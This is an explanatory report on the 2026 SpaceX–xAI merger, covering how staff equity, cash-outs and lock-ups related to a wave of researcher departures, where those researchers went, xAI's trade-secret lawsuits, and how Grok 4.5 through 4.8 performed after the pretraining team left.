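The stock split in May then gave every shareholder five times as many shares. The agreement also confirms that a SpaceX share was priced at $526.59 before the split, since SpaceX used that figure to calculate how many shares to withhold for tax.

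The merger did not speed up vesting for staff, so an engineer with two years left to serve on 1 February still had two years left afterwards. But some customers held xAI warrants, another kind of right to buy shares, and according to SpaceX's prospectus, the merger made all of those vest at once.

SpaceX offered every current or former employee, contractor and consultant of xAI and its subsidiaries, apart from Musk, the option to take cash for all or part of their vested equity. On the day of the purchase, Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*, had reported only that "some xAI executives" could take cash. Those who chose cash for their RSUs were due to receive it by 15 March.

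SpaceX paid current and former xAI employees $2.413 billion in the first quarter of 2026 as part of the merger, so either many people accepted payment or a few with very large holdings did. The prospectus does not break the sum down by person or team, and the total may include payments to X staff as well as to the people who built Grok.

### Why shares can hold people or free them

Leaving can be costly because employees who resign normally forfeit their unvested shares. SpaceX describes three usual vesting schedules for restricted stock units (RSUs) across the combined company. In one, a quarter vest after the first year and the rest vest every three months until the end of the fourth. In another, the first eighth vests after six months. The slowest takes five years. It is unclear which schedule applied to the Grok teams.

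SpaceX's accounts give some idea of how much early staff can lose. In 2025, the companies that now make up SpaceX cancelled 42 million restricted shares, worth about $4.4 billion at the merger price. The shares were worth almost nothing when granted, which suggests they dated from xAI's founding. Two xAI co-founders left in 2025, but the accounts do not identify the holders or explain the cancellations.

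Vested shares have the opposite effect, especially once people can sell them. Employees of a private company often have to wait for a tender offer to sell, and SpaceX has long given its employees something similar. In 2025, it bought back $522 million of stock at market value from current and former employees who had held the shares for more than six months. GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal* mentions a pre-merger insider share sale that valued SpaceX at $800 billion. For xAI's staff, the choice to take cash in February worked much like a tender offer.

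Being able to sell shares can matter even more to someone with options. Many companies give people who leave only a few months to exercise their options, and at a private company they may have to pay the purchase price, and perhaps tax, without being able to sell any shares. The cash choice removed that problem for vested options.

A lock-up delays sales after a listing, so that a flood of shares does not push down the price. Musk agreed to wait 366 days, and several other shareholders agreed to hold some of their shares into 2027. For everyone else, probably including most employees, SpaceX set a lock-up of 180 days with several early releases:

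- People could sell 20% of their locked shares from the second full trading day after the second-quarter results.
- They could sell another 10% at the same time if the share price had closed at least 30% above the offer price on five of the ten trading days up to the results.
- A further 7% came free on each of five dates between the 70th and 135th days.
- The third-quarter results released 28%, and the rest comes free on the 180th day.

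The 180th day after 11 June, the day before trading began, is 8 December. Employees could sell some shares earlier to pay the tax due on vesting.

The lock-up covers the shares that existed before the listing, whoever owns them, so former employees have to wait as long as current ones to sell. The listing affected the decision to leave by bringing closer the day when people could sell their vested shares, but it also gave them a reason to stay if they expected the price of their unvested shares to rise.

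### An invented example

Suppose an engineer had 40,000 xAI RSUs at the time of the merger, half of them vested. The engineer and her pay figures are invented, but the exchange terms and SpaceX share prices are real.

She could exchange her 20,000 vested RSUs for $1,509,200 in cash, before tax, or for 2,866 SpaceX shares, which became 14,330 after the split in May. Her 20,000 unvested RSUs also became 14,330 shares after the split, but she would receive those quarterly over the next two years, and only if she stayed.

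In March a rival offers her the same salary plus $2 million of its own shares over those two years. To compare the offers, she has to guess what SpaceX's shares will be worth.

| SpaceX share price | Value of her unvested half | Better choice financially |
|---|---:|---|
| $105.32 (merger price, adjusted for the split) | $1.51 million | Leave, by $490,000 |
| $135 (offer price in June) | $1.93 million | Leave, by about $65,000 |
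| About $161 (end of first day's trading) | $2.30 million | Stay, by about $300,000 |
| $125.33 (close on 4 August) | $1.80 million | Leave, by about $200,000 |

The break-even price is about $140. She could not have known in March whether the shares would be worth more or less than that, and the rival's shares might also rise or fall, or be hard to sell.

The table omits her vested half because she keeps it whether she stays or goes. It could still affect her decision, since with $1.5 million in cash she might accept a riskier offer or resign without one. But if she took the cash, she would miss a gain of about $425,000 at the June offer price.

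Resigning a week before a quarterly vesting date would mean losing about 1,790 shares, worth roughly $240,000 at the offer price. If many of the people who really left timed their resignations for financial reasons, the departures should cluster just after vesting dates. SpaceX has not published those dates for individual employees.

### Did people leave to cash out?

Current and former staff had the same choice in February, so nobody needed to leave to get the cash. Leaving also didn't help anyone sell shares sooner after the listing. If the cash-out explanation is right, it must be because the money removed a reason to stay.

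The dates also count against the listing as the main cause.

| Date in 2026 | What people could do with vested shares | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| 2–27 February | Choose cash instead of SpaceX stock | Wu and Ba around 10 February; Pohlen probably late in the month |
| March | Receive the cash, if they had chosen it | Zhang, Dai and Nordeen left; Kroiss told people he was leaving |
| First half of May | Hold them, with the listing a month away | Coding, world model and voice leaders left |
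| 12 June | Hold them under the lock-up | The more than 50 had already left |
| 6 August | Sell up to 20% of locked shares | The more than 50 had already left |

*SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026) put the August release at more than 900 million shares. The lock-up had kept SpaceX employees from selling until then, according to *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (Michigan Public, 2026). But the release came almost three months after The Information counted more than 50 departures.

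The extra 10% would have required closing prices of at least $175.50. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports a close of only $125.33 on 4 August, after a 9.4% rise that day. Condon's figure also matches the basic release without the extra shares. Someone who left in May with only locked SpaceX shares therefore had to keep at least 80% of them until the next release two weeks later.

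People who cared only about the listing had good reason to stay through the spring, because they would have vested more shares before the price became public. Unless a new employer compensated them, people who resigned in April or May lost the value of their unvested shares, and the offer price in June turned out to be 28% above the merger price.

The February cash offer fits the dates better. The deadline for choosing cash, and most of the payments, fell within the seven weeks in which the last co-founders left. Wu and Ba left before the deadline but could still choose cash for awards that had already vested. They would have lost only awards due to vest after they left. For the same reason, Pohlen's exit at about the time of the deadline is weak evidence that the offer influenced him.

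Both reorganisations and the audit fell in the same weeks, so the timing cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the upheaval. Some of the 50 were dismissed or laid off rather than choosing to leave, so their departures need no financial explanation.

There is very little evidence about whether shares influenced any individual's decision to leave. Wu, Ba, Zou and Kazemi did not give selling shares as a reason in the remarks that news outlets quoted, though few people would in a farewell post. The table of individual shareholdings in SpaceX's prospectus covers directors, top executives and owners of more than 5%, and lists none of the departing researchers.

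Zou's departure is the clearest evidence against the idea that people left because they could sell their shares. He left after three months, and even the fastest of SpaceX's usual RSU schedules vests nothing until six months, so he probably had no vested shares to sell. Many other recent hires would also have had none, or only a small part, of their shares vested.

Kazemi remarked on slower growth at a company of SpaceX's size. Slower growth is a reason to value future share awards less, which would make a rival's offer look better. This financial motive is different from wanting to sell shares he already had. As a former employee, he could still have taken cash for any vested shares.

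Cash probably mattered most to people who had been at xAI for two or three years, because they had the most shares to sell and the fewest left to vest. If they were already exhausted or had lost their roles, a large payment in March could have been enough to make them leave. Newer staff had less cash and more unvested shares to forfeit, so a rival's offer had to be worth more than those SpaceX shares.

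## Where the leavers went

Many of those who left accepted offers from Meta or Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025. Both companies wanted experienced researchers in early 2026 because Meta was rebuilding its AI group and Thinking Machines had lost much of its founding team.

### About thirty people unaccounted for

Ashraf relays that at least 11 people went to Meta, at least seven to Thinking Machines and at least two to Anthropic. The new employers of about 30 others are unknown, which is only an estimate because the total of 50 is also a minimum.

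It is also unclear whether all 20 are among the more than 50 who left after the purchase. Anthropic has hired its two since the start of the year, so one of them could have left xAI in January, before the purchase. One could also be Ross Nordeen, whom The Information counted separately as a co-founder. The figures for Meta and Thinking Machines may also include co-founders.

Some of the 30 may have gone to OpenAI, which is missing from the list even though it had hired at least eight people from xAI by the autumn of 2025. Those laid off might still have been looking for work in mid-May, and those who had started companies may have been waiting to raise money before announcing them.

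Ashraf names none of the 20. Nordeen's move is public because he announced it himself. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in May to "focus on compute". Anthropic was expanding its data centres quickly and had just agreed to rent Colossus 1 from his former employer. Nordeen had earlier built supercomputing capacity at Tesla, so his experience suited Anthropic's needs. In his announcement, he praised both companies and wrote that he and the Anthropic team "share a similar vision".

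### Meta's rebuilding

Meta had been trying to catch up in AI for about a year. Its Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception in 2025, and that June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company. The deal brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reports that Meta then dissolved the team that had built Llama and cut about 600 jobs from its research and infrastructure units. It also reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left after the company asked him to report to Wang.

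Meta was therefore short of senior people for its highest-priority work. It planned to lay off 8,000 people from 20 May in other areas, such as virtual reality and sales, and spend the savings on AI. Someone who had recently helped train Grok on one of the world's largest clusters would have been useful immediately.

In March, The Next Web (2026) cited reports of pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years. The best-known offer, to Thinking Machines co-founder Andrew Tulloch, was reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years, though he probably did not receive that much. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) reports that the package could have reached that value only under certain conditions, and that Tulloch turned it down before joining later on undisclosed terms.

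Ashraf described the packages Meta gave the people from SpaceXAI as substantial, but the amounts are unknown. Most of them surely got far less than the famous names. But even if all 11 had received $75 million a year, Meta would have paid $825 million a year, or about 2% of its free cash flow in 2025. SpaceXAI would therefore have struggled to keep anyone Meta badly wanted.

### Thinking Machines' vacancies

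Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, then lost much of the team its investors had backed. By April 2026, five of its founding members had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly first tried to buy the company for about $1 billion, which would be oddly low unless he made the offer before the July funding round.

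The three who returned to OpenAI, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, left in the same week of January. Murati told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", while OpenAI said it did not share her concerns. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) named two more researchers who were leaving at about that time. Joshua Gross, who had built the start-up's main product, a model fine-tuning tool called Tinker, went to Meta in March.

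Devendra Chaplot was the founding member who joined xAI. He had helped train several models at the French company Mistral before working on Tinker. According to New India Abroad, he announced in March that he would work closely with Musk on superintelligence. xAI's last co-founders were leaving that same month.

Thinking Machines hired at least seven people from SpaceXAI, which made up in number, though perhaps not in seniority, for most of the nine founding members it had lost. The seven's reasons for accepting are less obvious. Kahn and Goldman argued in January that young labs had trouble keeping researchers because they could not match the cash that Meta or Google paid and had fewer chips and few products. Someone leaving SpaceXAI for Thinking Machines would have given up access to Colossus and shares that were about to trade publicly.

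Vahid Kazemi expected small AI companies to grow faster, which may have attracted some of the leavers. The computing gap was also due to narrow. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites Thinking Machines' agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia for one gigawatt of computing capacity from early 2027, and reports that the lab was close to raising another $5 billion. FutureSearch judged that these resources should let the lab replace the people it lost.

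### What a new employer gains, and what it may not take

A lab that hires an experienced researcher mostly gains judgement. If a training run becomes unstable after three weeks, someone who has seen this before may recognise the pattern and know which two or three causes to check first, while a team new to the problem could lose days of computing on a whole data centre. Former colleagues who move together also know how to divide work. And each new hire knows who at the old lab is good and who is unhappy, which makes the next round of recruiting easier.

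California law generally lets researchers leave to work for a rival. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. That includes ordinary non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a rival for some period after leaving. Since 2024 the state has applied the rule even to agreements signed elsewhere. xAI had its headquarters in Palo Alto, so the rule probably covered many of the people who built Grok. By contrast, London-based Google DeepMind has held departing researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months on full salary, according to The Next Web.

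Owners who sell their stake in a business are an exception, and may agree not to compete with the buyer. SpaceX might in principle have asked xAI's co-founders for such a promise when they exchanged their shares. Nordeen joined Anthropic within two months of leaving, which suggests that he, at least, made no such promise or that SpaceX chose not to enforce it.

Under federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and private training methods "comfortably satisfy these criteria", according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. A researcher may therefore bring a general understanding of reinforcement learning to Meta, but not Grok's code or a file listing the exact mixture of its training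 data.

What researchers remember is harder to police, because they cannot choose to forget which approaches failed. A detailed recipe can remain a trade secret even if a researcher has only memorized it. But California courts have refused to bar people from new jobs merely because they would inevitably draw on such knowledge. The former employer generally has to show that someone took, disclosed or used a secret, or threatened to do so.

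### xAI's lawsuits

xAI has tried to show this twice, in suits that both predate the purchase and so do not concern the more than 50 people. The first was against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had joined in 2024 and helped train Grok. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, the company accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer access law and committing fraud. It alleged that Li had admitted taking files and that it had found more on his devices, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Ex-Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI*.

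The complaint also alleged that Li had sold $7 million of xAI stock. If so, at least one engineer sold a large holding months before the merger gave everyone else the chance.

Accounts of the case differ on whether Li ever worked for OpenAI. Stocktwits reports that he joined, but OpenAI denies this, according to Konduparty (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) describes him as an engineer who "intended to join". Perhaps he accepted a job but never started.

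In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to steal secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI refile. She wrote that xAI had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes a passage in which she added that xAI had alleged no facts showing that the eight used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

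Under the federal statute, a plaintiff normally has to show that the new employer knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly, so a company is not automatically responsible for what a recruit did before arriving. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, made a similar point in February about xAI's case against OpenAI. She suggested that if the government established a theft, the main question would become "what did OpenAI know, and when did it know it?" Her comments appear in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*.

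xAI's second attempt concentrated on Li and failed on this very point. On 15 June Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She also held that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. This time she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again.

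xAI appealed. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) summarises its opening brief of August, which argues that Lin set "an impossibly high bar" and gave too little weight to allegations from former employees. The appeal was still at that early stage in late August. Lin's rulings concern OpenAI's liability and do not decide whether Li took anything, which is the subject of the separate suit against him.

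If her reasoning stands, SpaceX would have little chance of winning a suit against Meta merely for hiring 11 people in about three months. It would need evidence about Meta's own conduct. Apple is attempting such a case against OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

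### What happened after the moves

Little is known about what former SpaceXAI staff have produced in their new jobs, because hundreds of people work on a large AI model and labs rarely publish who did what. Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, on 8 April. Anyone who joined Meta after SpaceX bought xAI had been there for nine weeks at most, too short to have shaped the model much. They could have contributed more to the later Muse models and assistant, which Meta had launched by early September.

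Some of them may already have moved again, given how quickly others have. Ethan Knight, who had worked at xAI, spent less than a month at Meta in 2025 before going to OpenAI, according to The Decoder (2025). Fried (2026) confirmed in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz, one of the three who returned to OpenAI in January, joined Meta in August.

Even Tulloch stayed at Meta for only about 11 months. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had put off leaving until the Muse launch succeeded. InternetUA reports that he went to Anthropic to make models train and run more efficiently. Thinking Machines also lost Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was affecting her health, and she reportedly returned to OpenAI.

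Chaplot's position is less clear. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, says he "subsequently" became an adviser to Sarvam, an Indian AI company. Advising is often part-time, so this does not show that he has left SpaceXAI.

Axios gives several reasons for this movement besides pay, including access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds. Some researchers also worry that AI will soon automate much of their own work, and want to use their bargaining power while they have it. That worry would apply at any lab, which makes SpaceXAI's losses look less specific to Musk. The retention rates that The Next Web cites, 67% of researchers at OpenAI and 78% at Google DeepMind, suggest the same. They would imply losses of a third and just over a fifth, close to the quarter that SpaceXAI may have lost. But The Next Web does not specify the period, and SpaceXAI's losses happened in only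 101 days.

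## The loss of the pretraining team

The most worrying losses at SpaceXAI were in pretraining. Two people who had led the pretraining team left in the spring of 2026, and some of their colleagues reportedly began to doubt that the company still meant to build leading models.

### What a pretraining team does

The team first chooses the mix of training data. More code usually makes a model better at programming, but leaves less room for other data. Good data is also limited, and a model learns less each time it trains on the same textbook. To compare mixes, the team trains a small model on each one and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen.

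Next the team chooses the size of the model and the length of the training. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Length means the number of tokens, the small pieces of text it reads. A standard approximation for the computing a run needs is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take it about nine days. For the same cost it could train a model twice as large on half as much text, or one half as large on twice as much.

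The lab can't afford to try all three, so it runs trials. A model with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the text needs only one ten-thousandth of the computing, which here means about two hours on 200 chips. After a few dozen trials the team fits a curve to the results, often of the form

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's prediction error, and E is the part of the error that no model could remove. The other constants come from the trials. The team can use the curve to estimate a model's error before paying to train it, but the estimate can be wrong. The best data mixture at a small scale is sometimes not the best at a large one, and a slight mistake in the exponents a and b throws off the estimate much more at full size.

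Once the real run starts, the main job is to keep it going. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 20,000 has a failure about every two hours. After each failure, the software restarts from the latest saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a ten-minute restart, each failure wastes 25 minutes on average, and nearly a fifth of the run is lost. Better recovery software could add as much computing power as a few thousand extra chips.

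Faults that don't stop the run are harder to deal with. A damaged chip may keep working but return slightly wrong numbers. The prediction error may also jump because of bad data, rounding errors, or parameter updates that are too large. The team can wait for the error to come down, go back to a checkpoint and skip the data that came just before the jump, or make the updates smaller.

Sometimes the best choice is to start a training run again. Suppose that on the fifth day of a nine-day run, the error is slightly above the predicted curve. The cause might be a bug, or the prediction might have been too optimistic, and the two are hard to tell apart at this point. Starting again would waste five days of the whole cluster's time, but continuing might produce a model that no amount of post-training can bring up to the level of its rivals.

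What a few people remember matters in pretraining because large runs are rare. A lab may do only a few a year, so even its experts get little practice, and many problems never show up in small trials. Logs record every setting and its result, but often not why someone chose it. An odd-looking setting may be left over from an old experiment, or it may be the only thing that keeps the run from crashing, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the person who chose it.

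This knowledge goes out of date as new chips introduce new faults and software updates fix old ones. Labs can also hire experienced people from each other, as xAI did with Devendra Chaplot. But what a newcomer knows about how runs went wrong at another lab is only partly useful.

### Kroiss and Zhuang

The Next Web reported that Manuel Kroiss, the co-founder who led pretraining, told people in March that he was leaving. Press accounts in May said that the team lead, Juntang Zhuang, had also left and that only a handful of people remained.

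Zhuang's exit is less certain than Kroiss's. The reports of it are secondhand, and on 30 May Zhuang's website still said Zhuang was a research scientist at xAI. That is weak evidence that Zhuang stayed, since people often update such pages months late. The team's size before the exits is also unknown, so "a handful" could mean that most of a large group had left or that a small group had lost two or three people.

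Zhuang had the right experience for the job. Zhuang's website lists roles as pretraining lead for Grok-2 mini and core contributor to the larger Grok-2. Zhuang previously worked at OpenAI as a core contributor to GPT-4o, a primary contributor to the image generator DALL·E 3, and the "sole inventor" of the method that let GPT-4 Turbo handle long texts. These are Zhuang's own descriptions, and many people work on models of this size. The earlier papers on the site include several on brain scans and autism, and others on reducing the memory needed to train certain kinds of neural network.

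Zhuang's early research also dealt with a central problem in pretraining, how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Adam, a method co-developed by xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, keeps running averages of the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each parameter, and of the gradient's square. It takes smaller steps where the average square is large. *AdaBelief Optimizer* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the average of g² with an average of (g − m)², where g is the latest gradient and m is the running average of past gradients. AdaBelief therefore takes a large step when the new gradient is close to the running average, and a small one when it is far from it.

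On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, AdaBelief was about as accurate as the simpler method researchers then preferred for such tasks. It was also highly stable when training an image generator, a type of model known for failing in training, and the generator produced better images than one trained with a well-tuned version of Adam. Those models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to Grok. But within about three months the lab had lost both a co-inventor of Adam and the lead author of AdaBelief, one of Adam's better-known variants.

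### Why some staff doubted the company's aims

Some employees reportedly concluded from the state of the team that SpaceXAI might no longer intend to build leading models. Improving an existing model does not require many pretraining specialists, but a company trying to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic would normally try very hard to keep them. The Colossus 1 deal with Anthropic had raised the same doubt.

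There are other ways to read the same facts. Musk may have wanted a leading model and failed to keep the people who could build it, or he may have thought others could do the work better. The timing may also have been partly natural, since a large run was nearly finished in mid-May and people often leave at the end of a long project, especially if they are already exhausted.

The models the company trained afterwards are better evidence than its staff's guesses in May. But people who had already left contributed a lot to the models it released in the summer.

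### Grok 4.5 and the old team

On 25 May, less than two weeks after the reports of the departures, Musk wrote that V9-Medium, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training. In the post, which appears in PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*, he described the test results as good and promised a public release in two to three weeks. The model was released just over six weeks after the post.

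V9-Medium was three times the size of the model that then ran Grok on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). SpaceXAI says the pretraining data for Grok 4.6, a later model in the same family, ends in January 2026. If V9-Medium used the same data, its main run probably began in late January or afterwards. Kroiss stayed until at least March. The old team therefore very likely chose the model's size and data, and supervised much of the run.

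V9-Medium became Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk described it as an "Opus-class model", meaning comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus. If anything, the model is evidence of how good the people who had left were, so it is poor evidence that the lab could do without them.

Cursor, which SpaceX was then buying, deserves some of the credit. Grok 4.5 was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes trillions of tokens of Cursor data that show how programmers and AI agents work on software. Musk said this data went into "supplementary training", in which a model that has finished its main run keeps learning to predict text from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. The Information, which had reported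 the exodus, also gave Cursor part of the credit in the headline of a later piece by Peers, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

Cursor also said that, to prepare the reinforcement learning, engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested a practice environment around it. Cursor estimated that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. This automation could make up for many missing people in post-training, but it helps much less with deciding whether to restart a pretraining run.

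An old copy of Cursor's code accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's coding test. Cursor disclosed this and left the test out of its launch results. Preparing data normally includes catching such leaks, but there is no way to tell whether a larger team would have caught this one.

Calling Grok 4.5 "Opus-class" was generous. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports scores for both Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, an older Opus model, on eight tests of coding and office work. Grok 4.5 did worse on seven.

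### How much the lab could add without a new base

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5. In late June Musk had said that new models "completely trained from scratch" would appear every month for the rest of the year. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as an extension of Grok 4.5, with longer supplemental training that used data from as late as June, so it is very probably the same pretrained model and not a new one trained from scratch.

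Nearly all of the difference between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came from work done after the exits, so it helps show what the company could do without the people who left. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks. Grok 4.5 scored 56 and Grok 4.6 scored 61, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 62. Grok 4.6 beat Fable 5 on three of nine other benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

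The improvement was large for a five-week period. Grok 4.6 leads Grok 4.5 by 227 points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work in which graders compare the work of two models and choose the better one. On the usual Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, that lead means Grok 4.6 would beat Grok 4.5 about 79% of the time.

Some of this required pretraining skill. Supplemental training uses much the same methods as the main run, and SpaceXAI credits an improved optimizer (the part of the software that adjusts the parameters) and a better training recipe. Someone at SpaceXAI or Cursor was clearly still doing this kind of work well in the summer. The lab also saved human effort by using Grok 4.5 to write the worked examples for fine-tuning its successor.

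SpaceXAI's launch figures make Grok 4.6 look a little better because they leave out Claude Opus 5, which the model card includes. Opus 5 beat Grok 4.6 on eight of 11 tests of coding and office work. Grok 4.6 won on two office tests and on CursorBench, which belongs to SpaceXAI's partner. Outside firms ran most of the tests, but SpaceXAI chose which ones to publish.

| Test and the firm that ran it | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
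|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GDPval-AA, office work (Artificial Analysis) | 1526 | 1753 | 1849 |
| DeepSWE, coding (Datacurve) | 54.0% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Marathon, very long coding tasks (Abundant AI) | 29.4% | 31.9% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, command-line work (Harbor) | 15.7% | 26.0% | 43.5% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark (Vals AI) | 12.9% | 15.8% | 11.7% |

Grok 4.6 was therefore close to the best public models in August, though usually not ahead of them. It was weakest on very long coding tasks, where it had barely improved on Grok 4.5. These scores don't show whether a longer round of post-training could fix that or whether the base model is the limit.

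### The first models of the new team

Grok 4.7 was out by late October. In mid-September, Musk had rated it about level with Opus 5.0 but not with Opus 5.1, and said its handling of non-text material still needed fixing, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). It is unclear whether Grok 4.7 has a new base model.

Grok 4.8 is a better test of the lab without its old pretraining team. Musk expected the 2.5-trillion-parameter model to finish training in mid-September, four months after the reports of Zhuang's exit, so other people probably supervised most or all of the run.

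| Model | Status by early December 2026 | Who probably ran the pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Released 8 July | Mostly the old team |
| Grok 4.6 | Released 12 August | Mostly the old team, with later additions |
| Grok 4.7 | Released by late October | Unclear |
| Grok 4.8 | In beta testing | Mostly or entirely their successors |
| Grok 5 | Unreleased | Perhaps both |

The results so far are disappointing. On 10 November, a user on X asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, and he answered that it was "not as good" (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*). He also said that the model's current state did not impress him (EconoTimes, 2026, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*). It is reasonable to believe these criticisms because Musk usually talks up his products.

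But Grok 4.8 was unfinished when he said this. It had completed pretraining and entered reinforcement learning, and its scores were still rising. Grok 4.6 showed how much the later stages can add. Musk blamed the delay on extensive changes to the fine-tuning data and on a rewrite of the lab's software. The rewrite replaced two widely used tools, JAX and SGLang, with the lab's own systems in C and C++.

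The rewrite took six to eight months and included pretraining, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Engineers who had worked on software for SpaceX's Starlink and Starship took part. New software can make every later training run faster, but it discards years of small corrections, and engineers have to find its new faults during a very expensive run. The departures may have made a rewrite more attractive, since fewer people were left who could explain the old code. The rewrite also made some of the lost knowledge less valuable, because it concerned software that the lab no longer uses.

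The lab changed its staff, its software and the size of its model within a few months, and any of the three could have contributed to Grok 4.8's weakness, so it can't be attributed to the departures alone. Rivals had also improved their models, and one that matched the best in August would have looked ordinary by November.

### Grok 5 and the question of intent

Musk still appears to want to build leading models, despite the suspicion that he had given up. On 8 April, after Kroiss had told people he was leaving, Musk said that Colossus II, the newer part of the Memphis complex, was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. In August he told investors that he planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, in the hope of making it the world's best AI engineer. A company content to rent out its chips would have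 had little reason to pay for training models that large or for completely rewriting the software.

It is less clear whether SpaceXAI can still build a leading model. In November 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. By that account, Grok 4.5 has half as many parameters as Grok 4, and Grok 4.8 also has fewer than Grok 4. A smaller model can be better than a larger one if its data and training are better, and it costs less to run. But SpaceXAI has not yet released a base model from the very large training runs that Musk announced.

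Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still not out by 7 December. SpaceXAI has not confirmed its final size or whether it will come from either of the runs under way in April. If it does, different people started and finished the run, and unwritten knowledge matters most in that kind of handover. The lab may instead have stopped those runs and started again on the new software.

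The departures cannot be the whole reason for the delay. Grok 5 was due by the end of March, when Kroiss was only just leaving, so the project was probably already late. The model's size alone could also explain much of the delay. If the lab increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, and the models were otherwise alike, a 6-trillion-parameter model would need 16 times as much computing as V9-Medium, and a 10-trillion-parameter model about 44 times as much.

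Musk said on 10 November that Grok 5 should overtake Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months. That would be January or February 2027, about a year after he first planned to release Grok 5.

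## How SpaceX replaced and reorganised the staff

SpaceXAI hired some replacements from other companies and took managers from SpaceX's satellite business. SpaceX then paid $60 billion in stock for Cursor, whose main product is a code editor with built-in AI.

### New hires

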